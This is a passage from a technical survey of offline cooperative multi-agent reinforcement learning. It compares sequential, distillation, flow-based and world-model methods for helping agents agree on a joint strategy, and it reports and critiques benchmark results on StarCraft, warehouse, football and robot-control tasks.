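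One step of the proof is the stronger claim that a full round of updates finds the best joint policy for the current values. The three-equilibrium game is a counterexample, since without entropy the agents stay at A although (C,C) has a higher value. The weaker result that no update lowers the score still holds, because each agent can always keep its old policy.

### Anticipating the next agent's reply

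A later method, *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026), avoids the bad equilibria by treating each simultaneous decision as a sequence of choices. Agent 2 learns a reply to every choice that agent 1 might make, and agent 1 then chooses with those replies in mind. In the three-equilibrium game, agent 2 learns to answer A with A, B with B and C with C. Agent 1 therefore compares payoffs of 5, 10 and 20, and picks C even if both agents began by always playing A.

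The agents do not need to communicate during execution. If they all see the full state, agent 2 can work out agent 1's policy for that state from its own copy of agent 1's policy. The paper proves convergence to the best joint policy in small tasks with full observation. With partial views, agents must predict one another's policies, and the proof no longer applies. The paper also shows that entropy is less dependable. In an online test where both agents started out playing A 60% of the time, a sequential method reached (C,C) with a strong entropy reward but ended at (A,A) with a weaker one.

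ACPO learns online. On a newer version of the StarCraft benchmark, it beat HAPPO, an online method that updates agents in turn, on all five maps. On one map, ACPO scored 13.98 and HAPPO scored 10.57. An offline version would need to estimate how well agent 2 could reply to choices that agent 1 rarely or never made. The records may not contain enough information for this, although they do in the three-equilibrium game.

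*ComaDICE* (2024), one of AlberDICE's offline successors, also penalises departures from the recorded frequencies of states and joint actions, but its objective covers the whole team's policy at once instead of one agent's best response.

### Results in games and larger tasks

Liu and colleagues tested both sequential methods on Penalty XOR, where (B,B) earns −2. Scores are averages over five seeds:

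| Joint actions in the dataset | Cloning | OMAR | CFCQL | OMIGA | AlberDICE | InSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B), (B,A) | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.64 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (A,A), (A,B), (B,A) | 0.23 | −2.00 | −0.38 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.73 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

InSPO failed on the three-record dataset when its agents updated simultaneously instead of taking turns. Because the rest of the method stayed the same, this is direct evidence that taking turns solves the agreement problem here.

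The results on Bridge were similar. On the optimal crossings, which average −1.26, AlberDICE scored −1.27 and InSPO −1.26. When the data also included 500 random episodes, AlberDICE scored −1.29 and InSPO −1.27, while cloning fell to −5.88 and CFCQL to −13.79.

Matsunaga and colleagues also tested AlberDICE on larger tasks. In the warehouse task, robots that see only nearby squares deliver shelves without blocking one another. The football and StarCraft scores are success rates. The table gives selected results, with standard errors over three seeds for the warehouse and five for the rest. "Best other" is the highest average among ICQ, OMAR, MADTKD and OptiDICE. MADTKD trains a central teacher and has each agent imitate its part, and OptiDICE is the single-agent method that AlberDICE extends.

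| Task | Cloning | Best other | AlberDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, small map, 6 robots | 8.90 ± 0.13 | 8.87 ± 0.22 | 9.65 ± 0.13 |
| Warehouse, tiny map, 6 robots | 14.06 ± 0.32 | 16.13 ± 1.21 | 15.72 ± 0.36 |
| Football, counter-attack, 4 players | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| Football, corner, 10 players | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.07 | 0.36 ± 0.04 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9 | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.06 |
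| StarCraft, corridor | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.00 |

AlberDICE usually did best, but the reason is less clear. Matsunaga and colleagues attribute its lead on the small warehouse map to narrow passages, which demand more coordination than the wide ones on the tiny map. *ACPO* instead describes the tiny map as demanding more coordination because it is more crowded. A high warehouse score is therefore weak evidence of better coordination.

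With α = 0.001, which almost removes the penalty, AlberDICE never succeeded in either the counter-attack or the corridor battle. With α = 1,000, which should make the reward almost irrelevant, its success rates were still 0.79 and 0.91, compared with 0.84 and 0.97 at the best setting. So most of its success in these two tasks seems to come from staying close to recorded joint behaviour, and only a little from improving on it.

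In the battle against nine marines, Matsunaga and colleagues classified 4.8% of AlberDICE's joint actions as out-of-distribution, compared with 16.5% for OMAR and 54.7% for ICQ. Cloning had only 0.1% but won less often than AlberDICE, so staying close to the data is not sufficient for good performance.

InSPO's advantage nearly disappears in StarCraft. Across four maps with four datasets each, it won 55% of battles on average and CFCQL won 54%, even though CFCQL's agents respond to recorded partners. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the battles having few competing strategies and the agents having similar individual goals. InSPO had the higher average on all four datasets that mixed expert and mediocre play, and the difference was statistically significant on two. On one of those, it won 78% of battles and CFCQL won 60%. Conflicting conventions are most likely in such mixtures, but any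 method that is good at picking out the better records also has an advantage on them.

The order in which agents update seems to matter little in practice. InSPO did about equally well with a random order, a fixed one and one that favoured agents with more to gain, and Qiao and colleagues found no significant effect when they reordered three agents in their sequential method. Training time is a bigger concern. InSPO took 1.2 to 3 times as long as CFCQL on the StarCraft maps, and AlberDICE's warehouse runs took 5 hours with two robots, 14 with four and 29 with six.

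## Learning the joint behaviour first and dividing it among the agents

Sequential methods build a joint strategy one agent at a time. Another family of methods first trains a model of the whole team's recorded behaviour, including the links between agents' choices, and then derives policies that the agents can follow separately. Such a model can capture information that separate clones lose. From the even XOR dataset, for example, it can learn that (A,B) and (B,A) each make up half the records and that the other two combinations never occur.

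Dividing the joint behaviour among the agents is the hard part, because agents that choose independently cannot reproduce correlations between their choices. They need some other mechanism for picking the same convention.

### Letting agents choose in order

The chain rule of probability splits any joint policy into one factor per agent:

π(**a** | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

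A policy in this form is autoregressive, meaning each agent's action is conditioned on the earlier agents' actions. In XOR, agent 1 can choose either action, and agent 2 then picks the other.

Cooperative Policy Agreement (CPA), the method of Zhou and colleagues, first trains an autoregressive teacher. The teacher is a modified version of ICQ, which learned to play (B,B) in Penalty XOR. The modification makes each agent's value and policy also depend on what the earlier agents chose.

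This change removes the cause of ICQ's mistake. Agent 2 now has separate values for playing B after A and after B, so the three recorded rewards in XOR no longer force the value of (B,B) to be 2. The teacher learns its policy by weighted cloning, which never trains it to choose a combination that doesn't occur in the data.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the mismatch set is empty for an autoregressive policy. Their definition for this case already requires every agent to choose an action that can still lead to an optimal joint action, given the earlier choices. If the last agent does so, the joint action is optimal and there is no mismatch. The proof therefore shows that choosing actions in order makes agreement possible, but the teacher must still learn the right replies from the data.

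The teacher is also awkward to use directly. Each agent has to wait for all the agents before it to choose, so the delay grows with the size of the team, and the agents have to communicate at every step.

### A pool of joint actions and a shared key

CPA removes the need for communication by turning the teacher into separate policies, as follows:

1. The teacher produces joint actions for the states in the dataset. A threshold on the probability of each action controls how varied these joint actions are.
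2. A network learns to turn each state into a pool of entries, each of which is a vector that encodes one joint action. During training, the algorithm encodes the teacher's joint action, finds the nearest entry in the pool and moves the two closer together.
3. Each agent gets a decoder, a network that turns an entry into that agent's own action. The decoders learn to reproduce the teacher's joint action between them.
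4. Another network learns to select an entry from the state and a random key, so that different keys lead to different entries.

After training, every agent carries a copy of the shared networks and its own decoder. The agents also need the same key at the same time, so Zhou and colleagues suggest giving them all the same random seed beforehand or using the current time as the seed. Each agent then computes the same entry and plays its own part of it.

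In XOR, the pool would contain (A,B) and (B,A). If the key selects (A,B), agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, although neither sees what the other does.

### Why the key is enough for agreement

With a shared key k, the team's policy is an average over keys:

π(**a** | s) = E_k[ π₁(a₁ | s, k) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, k) ]

For any one key, the agents choose independently, so their choices are linked only through the key they share. In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, Lee and colleagues prove that one shared bit is enough to reproduce the even mixture of (A,B) and (B,A) exactly. A mixture of K conventions needs at most log₂ K bits, rounded up, so three bits are enough for eight conventions with any number of agents.

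The key works like one of Boutilier's conventions, but the teacher finds the optima in the data, so the designer does not have to identify them. Agents also don't have to respond to a partner's changing policy, because the teacher learns the links between agents as a single model and each decoder then learns a fixed part. CPA is therefore a counterexample to Hedman and colleagues' claim that strategy agreement relies on agents adapting to one another, at least when every agent sees the full state.

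The key does not have to be random. A team's expected return is an average over keys, so some fixed sequence of keys must do at least as well as that average. Varying the key is useful for other reasons, such as preparing agents to work with people who may follow different conventions.

However, a shared key cannot replace missing information. In the invented button game, agent 2 needs to know the colour of the light, and a key chosen beforehand contains no information about it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of CPA. Every agent computes the pool from the full state, so agents that see different parts of the state may compute different pools, and the same key may then select different joint actions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents could exchange observations in this case. That would bring back communication, but all the agents could send their observations at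 once instead of waiting for one another.

The key does not help with fine-tuning. It selects among joint actions that the teacher learned from the records, so if all of these are badly calibrated, the selected one will be too.

### What the experiments show about CPA

Besides XOR, where CPA always succeeded, Zhou and colleagues tested it on the message-sending task Aloha and on Sensor, in which sensors have to scan the same targets together. The scores are averages over five seeds:

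| | Cloning | AlberDICE | Autoregressive teacher | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, poor data | 15.91 | 15.23 | 28.86 | 28.39 |
| Sensor, medium data | 20.20 | 23.83 | 28.95 | 28.71 |
| Sensor, good data | 28.32 | 17.00 | 29.67 | 29.22 |
| Aloha, poor data | 2.25 | 49.24 | 74.43 | 73.12 |
| Aloha, medium data | 1.52 | 49.42 | 74.85 | 73.25 |
| Aloha, good data | 1.61 | 48.31 | 76.12 | 75.34 |

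CPA scored within about 2% of its teacher in every case, so dividing the joint policy among the agents reduced performance very little. Its lead over AlberDICE on Aloha is far larger than the variation between seeds. On good Sensor data, though, cloning did almost as well as CPA, and on good Bridge data, CPA and AlberDICE had close scores (−1.24 and −1.27).

These scores provide little evidence about the key itself. To compare CPA with methods that always take the same action in a given state, Zhou and colleagues limited the pool to one entry, so there was no choice for the key to determine. The table therefore supports the autoregressive teacher and the decoders.

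The evidence for the key comes from another experiment, in which the pool held many joint actions. One task, Permutation, is a larger version of XOR in which all the agents must choose different actions. Four agents each choosing at random among four actions would succeed only 4!/4⁴, or about 9%, of the time. CPA's agents were almost that unpredictable individually, with an entropy of up to 1.85 bits out of a possible 2, yet the team's score fell only slowly as the variety increased. Aloha gave a similar result, with entropy reaching 0.85 bits out of 1.

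### Splitting the score in sequence

Qiao and colleagues also put the agents in order, but only during training. Their method, called OMSD, is designed for continuous actions and has no pool or key. It uses the score function of the recorded behaviour μ, which is the gradient of the log-probability:

score(**a**) = ∇ log μ(**a** | s)

The score gives the direction in which recorded actions become more common fastest. If one agent's recorded actions follow a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation σ, the score at a is (m − a)/σ², so following it moves the action back towards the centre.

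A separate score for each agent would cause the familiar problem, because it would pull the agent towards any of its own common actions, whichever convention they belonged to. OMSD instead splits μ by the chain rule and moves agent i's action in the direction

∇Q(s, **a**) + (1/β) ∇ log μᵢ(aᵢ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

where both gradients are with respect to aᵢ, and β sets how strongly the data restrain the agent. The first term uses a centralised critic without value decomposition and raises the team's estimated value. The second keeps agent i's action consistent with what the earlier agents do. Both use the agents' current actions, so this is not a form of BRUD. Using current partners was disastrous for CFCQL on expert data, but OMSD's second term is meant to keep the team close to joint actions that the critic knows.

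A test by Qiao and colleagues shows why the order matters. Two agents each choose a number, and the records cluster around (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). Suppose agent 1 plays 0.8 and agent 2 plays −0.8. Agent 2's own records peak at −0.8, so a separate score would leave it there. The sequential score accounts for agent 1's choice, so it moves agent 2 towards 0.8.

The second term is only part of the joint score. The full score for agent 1 would also include how its action affects the probability of agent 2's action, which OMSD leaves out. The omission helps in this example because, with the full score, each agent would move towards the other's convention at the same rate, and they would meet at (0,0), between the two clusters. Under OMSD, agent 1 stays where it is and agent 2 moves to match it.

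Qiao and colleagues use diffusion models to learn the score. They add random noise to recorded actions and train a network to predict that noise. Reversing the sign of the predicted noise and dividing by the noise level gives an estimate of the score. The finished policies are ordinary networks, and the agents can act simultaneously.

In the two-number test, the best joint actions were (1,1) and (−1,−1), slightly beyond the centres of the two clusters. OMSD and a central learner earned the full reward of 1 every time, while two versions with separate scores averaged 0 and varied widely. OMSD therefore solved the agreement problem here and improved on the typical record.

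OMSD had the highest average score on 11 of 13 larger datasets. The largest gains came from poor data. On random data from a task in which three predators chase a prey, it scored 133.9 and the next best method, CFCQL, scored 78.5. The two exceptions were expert data from a navigation task, where OMSD scored 102.3 and the best method scored 126.3, and random HalfCheetah data, where OMSD scored 15.6 and CFCQL scored 39.7. Qiao and colleagues attribute both results to a weak critic.

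The comparison favours OMSD in some ways. It leaves out a group of smaller navigation and chasing datasets on which training produced nothing useful. Qiao and colleagues also tuned OMSD's critic separately for each dataset but took the other methods' scores from earlier papers.

### Policies with more than one peak

OMSD uses diffusion only in training. Other methods use generative models to choose actions, because the usual policy for continuous actions outputs the centre and width of a single bell curve, which is too simple a shape. If half of an agent's recorded actions are near 0.8 and half are near −0.8, the best-fitting curve is centred on 0, so the agent's most likely action is one that rarely appears in the records.

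Diffusion and flow-matching policies can keep both peaks. In flow matching, training pairs a random noise vector x₀ with a recorded action x₁ and draws a straight line between them:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

A network learns the velocity, x₁ − x₀, at points along such lines. To generate an action, the policy starts from new noise and follows the learned velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. A diffusion policy also starts from noise but often takes many more steps to remove it.

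Keeping both peaks prevents averaging, but separate policies can still mix conventions, as the clones did in XOR. A generative model of the whole team avoids both problems, but the joint behaviour it learns must still be divided among the agents.

MADiff trains a diffusion model on the whole team's behaviour, and in its decentralised version each agent also predicts what its teammates will do. DoF splits the diffusion process into one part per agent. Both generate actions slowly. MAC-Flow, the method in *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*, trains a joint flow, then trains a fast policy for each agent to imitate its part of the flow while raising the team's estimated value. On two StarCraft benchmarks, it chose actions about 14.5 times faster than the diffusion methods. Its average reward matched DoF's on the older benchmark (15.6) and was slightly lower on the newer one (13.1 compared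 with 14.0). *CoFlow* (2026) instead keeps the agents linked while a joint flow generates their actions in a few steps. In CODA, Hedman and colleagues use diffusion to produce new training data.

### What MAC-Flow loses in the division

In MAC-Flow, the joint flow receives every agent's observation oᵢ and random noise zᵢ, but each agent's final policy receives only its own. The distillation loss is the average squared difference between the joint flow's actions and those of the separate policies. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* proves that the square root of this loss limits how far the separate policies can be from the joint flow. It therefore also limits how much value they can lose, provided that small changes in action cause only small changes in value.

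The guarantee is useful only if the loss can become small. Lee and colleagues show that the best separate policy for agent i plays the average of the joint flow's actions, given oᵢ and zᵢ. Suppose the flow chooses between (−1,1) and (1,−1) using agent 1's noise alone. Agent 1 can copy its part exactly. Agent 2 cannot see that noise, so it learns to play 0, the average of 1 and −1. Its average squared error is 1, and more training cannot reduce it.

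MAC-Flow's own test is easier in this respect. Three agents have to cover three landmarks, and their actions in the joint flow were strongly linked at first. The link weakened as each agent settled on a landmark, and the separate policies then came close to the joint flow. This suggests that dividing a flow works well once one convention dominates, but the test doesn't show what happens when several remain.

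Lee and colleagues try to give the agents a better joint flow to copy. Ordinary training pairs noise with recorded actions at random, so similar noise can lead to conflicting conventions, and the flow may then produce actions in between. Their method, MoSDOT, first assigns each region of the noise to one recorded joint action or a group of similar ones. This helps, but agents that copy the flow's action frequencies independently still face a basic limit. In XOR, they succeed with probability (1 − m)²/2, where m is the share of the flow's actions that are in between. This probability is 0.32 when m is 0.2 and only 0.5 when the flow is perfect. When Lee and colleagues gave the agents a shared random signal, which works like CPA's key, the team's actions concentrated on the two valid combinations.

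On larger tasks, MoSDOT averaged 82.6 on four datasets from a landmark task, compared with 65.8 for MAC-Flow, but on the newer StarCraft benchmark it averaged 11.9, below MAC-Flow's 13.1.

### SCOUT: using values when the agents act

*Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* presents SCOUT, which trains a separate flow for each agent, instead of a joint model, to imitate that agent's recorded actions. It also learns a value for each agent, and these add up to the team's value, Q₁ + … + Qₙ. The flows are not trained to raise these values, which the agents use only when choosing actions, so that training does not discard any of the recorded conventions too early.

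At each step, an agent generates ten candidate actions from its flow and can then refine them. Every refinement moves a candidate a by a small amount in the direction

average over candidates b of [ k(b, a) ∇Qᵢ(b)/α + ∇k(b, a) ]

where the gradients are with respect to b. The function k measures similarity and is close to 1 for nearby candidates and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term moves a towards higher values, using the slopes at nearby candidates as well as its own. The second pushes candidates apart, so that they don't all end up in the same place. The constant α sets the balance between the two. After L refinements, the agent plays the candidate with the highest value. If L is 0, it simply plays the best of the ten original candidates.

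The agents share neither messages nor a key, and the paper proves that their chosen actions are uncorrelated given what they observe. They can therefore agree only if each agent's values favour its part of the same convention.

The paper also limits how much the team can lose. Suppose the additive values are never wrong about the team's true value by more than δ. Let π_L be the team's policy after L refinements and π* the policy that refinement would ideally reach. If J is the expected value plus α times the entropy, and J* is the highest possible J, then

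J* − J(π_L) ≤ α KL(π_L ‖ π*) + 4δ

More refinements reduce the first term under ideal conditions, but nothing at run time can reduce the second. In XOR, the simplest agreement problem, every additive function is wrong by at least ½ for some joint action, which makes the second term at least 2. Success and failure differ by only 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for XOR.

SCOUT also has BRUD's fine-tuning problem. In the invented game with its peak at (1,1), suppose the recorded numbers are independent and average 0. The closest additive fit then leaves out the xy term, and each agent's value peaks at 0.5. More refinements would therefore only bring both agents closer to 0.5, where BRUD also leaves them.

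The paper illustrates SCOUT with a game whose reward peaks at 4 for the joint action (−1,1) and at 2 for (1,−1). Only about 10% of the 400 records lie near each peak. After five refinements, SCOUT's agents moved towards the better peak, while MAC-Flow's agents, with the same kind of critic, stayed near (0,0). But the unequal rewards make agreement easier, because they can give agent 1 a higher value for −1 and agent 2 a higher value for 1. If the peaks were equally high and equally common in the data, exact additive values would favour neither peak, and the agents would have to guess.

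On larger tasks, SCOUT had the highest average on both benchmarks, over eight seeds:

| | MADiff, decentralised | DoF | MAC-Flow | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 12 datasets | 14.4 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Simulated robots, 12 datasets | 68.5 | – | 76.4 | 82.1 |

SCOUT's lead on StarCraft depends on which results one uses for the other methods. On the same twelve datasets, the scores in *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* average 15.7 for MAC-Flow and 15.9 for DoF, which leaves SCOUT only slightly ahead.

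On the robot tasks, about 95% of SCOUT's lead over MAC-Flow comes from two Hopper datasets. SCOUT scored 67.6 to MAC-Flow's 25.8 on the medium dataset and 53.0 to 29.6 on medium-replay. On medium-replay, SCOUT's agents made no refinements when acting and chose the best of their original candidates. The same was true on 8 of the 24 datasets, including all four from Ant. Refinement often helped on the others, but ten refinements sometimes did worse than three, probably because they moved actions too far from the data for the critic to evaluate reliably.

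## Restoring interaction: learned simulators and limited real practice

MOMA-PPO, the method of Barde and colleagues, lets agents practise together without interacting with the real environment. It uses the records to train a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and joint action. It then trains the agents inside this simulator with an algorithm designed for online learning. If some real interaction is possible, the agents can instead train offline and then practise in the real environment. In both cases, the agents experience their partners' current behaviour.

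### Building the simulator

Agents that train in a flawed simulator can learn to exploit its errors, earning high simulated rewards for behaviour that fails in reality. To guard against this, MOMA-PPO trains seven models and keeps the five that best predict records held back from training. The five should make similar predictions where records are plentiful, but they tend to differ where records are scarce because there is too little data to constrain them. This is epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

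Each model takes the global state and the joint action and outputs a normal distribution for the next state, another for the reward, and a probability that the episode ends. The simulator averages the five predicted rewards and ends the episode if most models predict an end. For the next state, it picks one model's prediction at random, because the average of five predicted states may be a state that could never occur. It also clips every predicted value to the range found in the dataset.

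MOMA-PPO measures disagreement in two ways. If r̂ₘ is the reward that model m predicts and r̄ is the average over the N = 5 models, then

ε_r = Σ (r̂ₘ − r̄)² / (N − 1)

The broader measure, ε_g, covers the next state as well as the reward. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the covariance matrix of these predictions across the five models. Since the reward is one of the predicted quantities, ε_g is never smaller than ε_r.

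### Practising in short rollouts

Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a recorded situation at random, together with the agents' recent observations and actions.
2. Let every agent draw an action from its current policy, using only what it can observe.
3. Let the simulator predict the next state and reward, and measure how much the models disagree.
4. Subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward.
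5. Continue from the predicted state until the rollout has lasted k steps or ε_g reaches a threshold.
6. Update all the policies on a batch of such rollouts, then generate new ones with the updated policies.

The penalised reward is

r̃ = r̄ − λ_r ε_r − λ_g ε_g

where λ_r and λ_g set the strength of the penalty. The table shows an invented rollout with k = 5, λ_r = 1, λ_g = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, which also caps both uncertainty measures.

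| Step | Five predicted rewards | r̄ | ε_r | ε_g | r̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 2.5, capped at 1 | 3.0, capped at 1 | 0.5 |

Step 3 has the highest predicted reward but the lowest penalised reward, and it ends the rollout two steps early. Stopping early does not itself penalise the agents, because the algorithm adds the critic's estimate of the last state's value, as if the episode had continued.

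The updates use multi-agent PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. It also limits each update, here by removing any incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20%. Barde and colleagues chose PPO because it learns only from rollouts from the latest policies, and a small change in one agent's policy can quickly make earlier team experience obsolete.

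### What joint practice adds

Practice helps with strategy agreement because each agent's rewards now depend on what its partner currently does. In the XOR game, if one agent starts to slightly favor one action, its partner has a reason to favor the other, just as in online training. PPO's small updates also matter, because agents in Twin Peaks could keep failing to coordinate if both switched fully to their best responses at the same time.

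The same process can fine-tune a strategy, because the agents keep adjusting to each other's latest changes. In Ant, one agent learned to steer for its three partners this way.

But MOMA-PPO changes more than the amount of interaction. Its policies start from scratch and are not rewarded for copying recorded actions. In the unfavourable version of the coordination game, copying pushed weighted cloning towards the failing combination. MOMA-PPO solved that game, but the experiment does not show how much of its success came from practice and how much from no longer being rewarded for copying.

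Practice doesn't guarantee the best convention either, even if the simulator predicts every payoff correctly. In the version of the three-equilibrium game where mismatches involving C carry a penalty of 40, agents that start by playing all three actions equally often would tend to agree on B, which is worth half as much as C.

### Which parts of MOMA-PPO matter

Barde and colleagues compared their penalty for disagreement with one based on aleatoric uncertainty, a model's estimate of the randomness in the environment. MOPO, an earlier single-agent method, uses the second kind. On the full-replay Ant data, the disagreement penalty did significantly better in every comparison except the one with full observation and early stopping, where the difference was not significant. This makes sense because Ant's simulated physics is deterministic, so there is no real randomness to measure.

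Good results required both the penalty on ε_g and early stopping, but not the separate penalty on ε_r, since ε_g already includes the reward. Without clipping, the predicted states grew so extreme within a few steps that the simulator could not produce ten-step rollouts. Changing the maximum rollout length from 5 to 50 steps made no significant difference, possibly because the uncertainty threshold ends many rollouts long before they reach the maximum.

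Replacing the learned simulator with the true one raised the average score on every Ant dataset. With full observation, scores on the medium, full-replay and expert data rose from 1.29–1.49 to 1.66–1.71. The three datasets scored almost the same with the true simulator, so most of the earlier difference between them seems to have come from what the models could learn from each. With partial observation and random data, the true simulator raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.47. Something else must be limiting those teams, most likely that every rollout begins in a situation produced by random behaviour.

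### Limits of the simulator

Every rollout starts from a recorded situation, so the agents never get more than k steps away from the data, no matter how much they practice. They cannot discover a goal that lies further away. Barde and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their agents are in effect solving a different task from the original, with different starting situations and an altered reward.

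The simulator also depends on the coverage of its data. Because of clipping, a robot cannot run faster in simulation than it ever did in the records, even if its agents have found a way to do so. Disagreement is also an imperfect warning, because five similar networks trained on the same narrow data may all make the same mistake, which makes the penalty too small.

Training also requires the global state, which the simulator takes as input, and a rule for converting each predicted state into each agent's observation. When the state is unavailable, Barde and colleagues suggest joining all the agents' observations. This works only if the observations jointly reveal everything that matters, because their simulator has no memory to infer the rest from.

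Simulated practice is also slow. The longest MOMA-PPO run took six days on one graphics processor, after up to three days of training for each world model.

### Newer simulators

Xiong and colleagues remove the need for the global state. Their method feeds all the agents' observations and actions into a network with memory, which compresses the team's history into an estimated state. An ensemble of models then predicts the next estimated state, the reward and each agent's next observation. They try to improve the models before any policy training begins, rather than penalising disagreement. They add the data in stages, continue training the same models on the growing set, and stop when predictions on held-out records no longer improve.

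Their method had a higher average score than MOMA-PPO in ten of twelve tests with simulated robots. Its average across all twelve was 36.5, compared with 25.8 for MOMA-PPO and 25.5 for separate cloning, on a scale where the reference expert scores 100. The gain over MOMA-PPO is large, but these tests provide little evidence about missing states, because every agent saw the robot's torso and its own joints, so the team's combined observations left little hidden.

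The paper also limits how much return the team can lose because its simulator is wrong:

Regret ≤ 2R_max √(1 − exp(−C·I / (1 − γ)))

Regret is the return of the best possible policy minus that of the best policy found in the simulator, and R_max reflects the scale of the returns. The term I measures how far the models' predictions are from the truth in recorded situations, and C is an upper bound on how much more often the relevant policies visit any situation and joint action than the records do.

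C is the difficult term for a team. With γ = 0.99 and a small error, I = 0.001, the bound is 31% of its maximum value if C is 1. If each of five agents chooses some action twice as often as it did in the records, and their choices are independent, the joint action occurs 2⁵ = 32 times as often. With C = 32, the bound is 98% of its maximum. An accurate simulator therefore guarantees little if the new team moves far from the recorded joint behaviour. The bound also assumes that training finds the best joint policy in the simulator, so it does not address whether the agents will agree on one.

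*Puzzle it Out*, by Li, Chen and their colleagues, presents LOGO, a "local-to-global" method that focuses on the accuracy of the learned simulator. LOGO predicts each agent's next observation, which is easier than predicting the whole state at once, and then works out the global state and reward from these predictions. A second part of the network predicts the state directly, and LOGO uses the distance between the two state predictions to measure uncertainty, so it doesn't need an ensemble. On three StarCraft maps, LOGO generated rollouts about four to five times as fast as an ensemble did.

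LOGO also draws uncertain steps less often when training the policies, instead of penalizing their predicted rewards. With medium data on three simulated robots, this scored 10 to 15% higher than a reward penalty. The paper's explanation is that predicted rewards in team tasks already contain errors, and a penalty distorts them further. Weighted sampling also seems to make longer rollouts safer. On a StarCraft map with six agents, LOGO did best with rollouts of 15 steps, while most of the other simulators did best with 10 or fewer.

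Results on the same map show how much the benefit of simulated data depends on the simulator's accuracy. MACQL, a cautious offline method, scored 16.8 on expert data alone. Adding simulated data from MAMBA, a world model designed for online learning, lowered its score to 15.6, while adding data from LOGO raised it to 19.1.

These two papers improve on MOMA-PPO's inputs, accuracy and efficiency, but neither tests its method on a game with several equally good conventions. *Puzzle it Out* also doesn't compare its method with MOMA-PPO. So the evidence that a learned simulator helps a team agree still comes mainly from Barde and colleagues' own experiments.

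### Fine-tuning that made things worse

Practice in the real environment avoids the simulator's errors. In offline-to-online learning, agents first train on a fixed dataset and then continue with new interaction. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this approach as underexplored for teams compared with single agents. *Sim2O* (2026) identifies the central difficulty as the shift from the situations in the dataset to those the team encounters as it changes.

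(The word "fine-tuning" has a broader meaning here. It refers to any further training of a trained policy, whether or not this improves how the agents fit together.)

Barde and colleagues tested the idea with MAIQL-ft. They trained MAIQL on the Ant data until it stopped improving, then trained it for the same length of time again while gradually adding new interaction data, until half of its stored data was new. The new data came from short rollouts in the true simulator, which started from recorded situations, rather than from full episodes. The last column of the table shows MOMA-PPO with the same true simulator.

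| Ant data | MAIQL | MAIQL-ft | MOMA-PPO, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation, random | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.17 |
| Full observation, medium | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.68 |
| Full observation, full-replay | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.66 |
| Full observation, expert | 1.24 | 1.06 | 1.71 |
| Partial observation, random | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Partial observation, medium | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Partial observation, full-replay | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.84 |
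| Partial observation, expert | −0.16 | −0.23 | 0.43 |

New interaction lowered MAIQL's average score in five of the eight cases. The largest gain, from 0.77 to 0.95, is within the variation between runs.

Barde and colleagues think the main cause is instability. MAIQL was already hard to train on fixed data, and they argue that data from constantly changing policies made training harder, because offline algorithms are not designed for data that changes as they learn. Training also soon became unstable, and the losses exploded, when they replaced PPO with MAIQL in MOMA-PPO's learned simulator.

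LOGO suggests that this is not true of offline algorithms in general. It trains MACQL, an offline method, on recorded steps mixed with simulated ones that it keeps generating during training, which works better than MACQL alone. The difficulty may come from MAIQL's critic, which was already prone to instability.

MAIQL-ft was also at a disadvantage because it received far less new experience than MOMA-PPO, and half of its data still showed how its partners used to behave. Weighted cloning limited it further, since that method can only copy good actions already in its data.

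Single agents often have trouble at this stage too, so teamwork may not be the cause. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) found that many methods either get worse when online training begins or improve very slowly. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports that a design that works in one setting can fail completely in another. Barde and colleagues did not fine-tune the single-controller version of IQL on Ant, so their results cannot show whether dividing control among four agents made fine-tuning harder.

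### Changing the learner for the online stage

*MA-FPPO* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with policies trained offline by MAC-Flow's procedure, discards the offline critic, and continues training online with multi-agent PPO and a new centralised critic. At the start of online training, each agent's policy is a single preferred action with some random variation around it, so it loses the flow's ability to represent several conventions at once.

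Online training raised the scores of teams pretrained on the worst datasets by 92% on a two-agent HalfCheetah task, 185% on four-agent Ant and 82% on a StarCraft map with eight marines. Offline pretraining also helped, as pretrained teams scored 29.8% higher on average than teams that learned from scratch over 38 comparisons with equal online budgets. However, some of those budgets ran to as many as 50 million steps, which few real teams could complete.

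The centralised critic helped much more in some settings than in others. When Zou and colleagues replaced it with one that used only local information, the score on medium HalfCheetah data fell from 5,764 to 3,867, but the score on expert data from a landmark task barely changed, from 577 to 573. When they removed a penalty that kept the policies close to where they started, scores rose on three of four tasks, in one case from 472 to 578.

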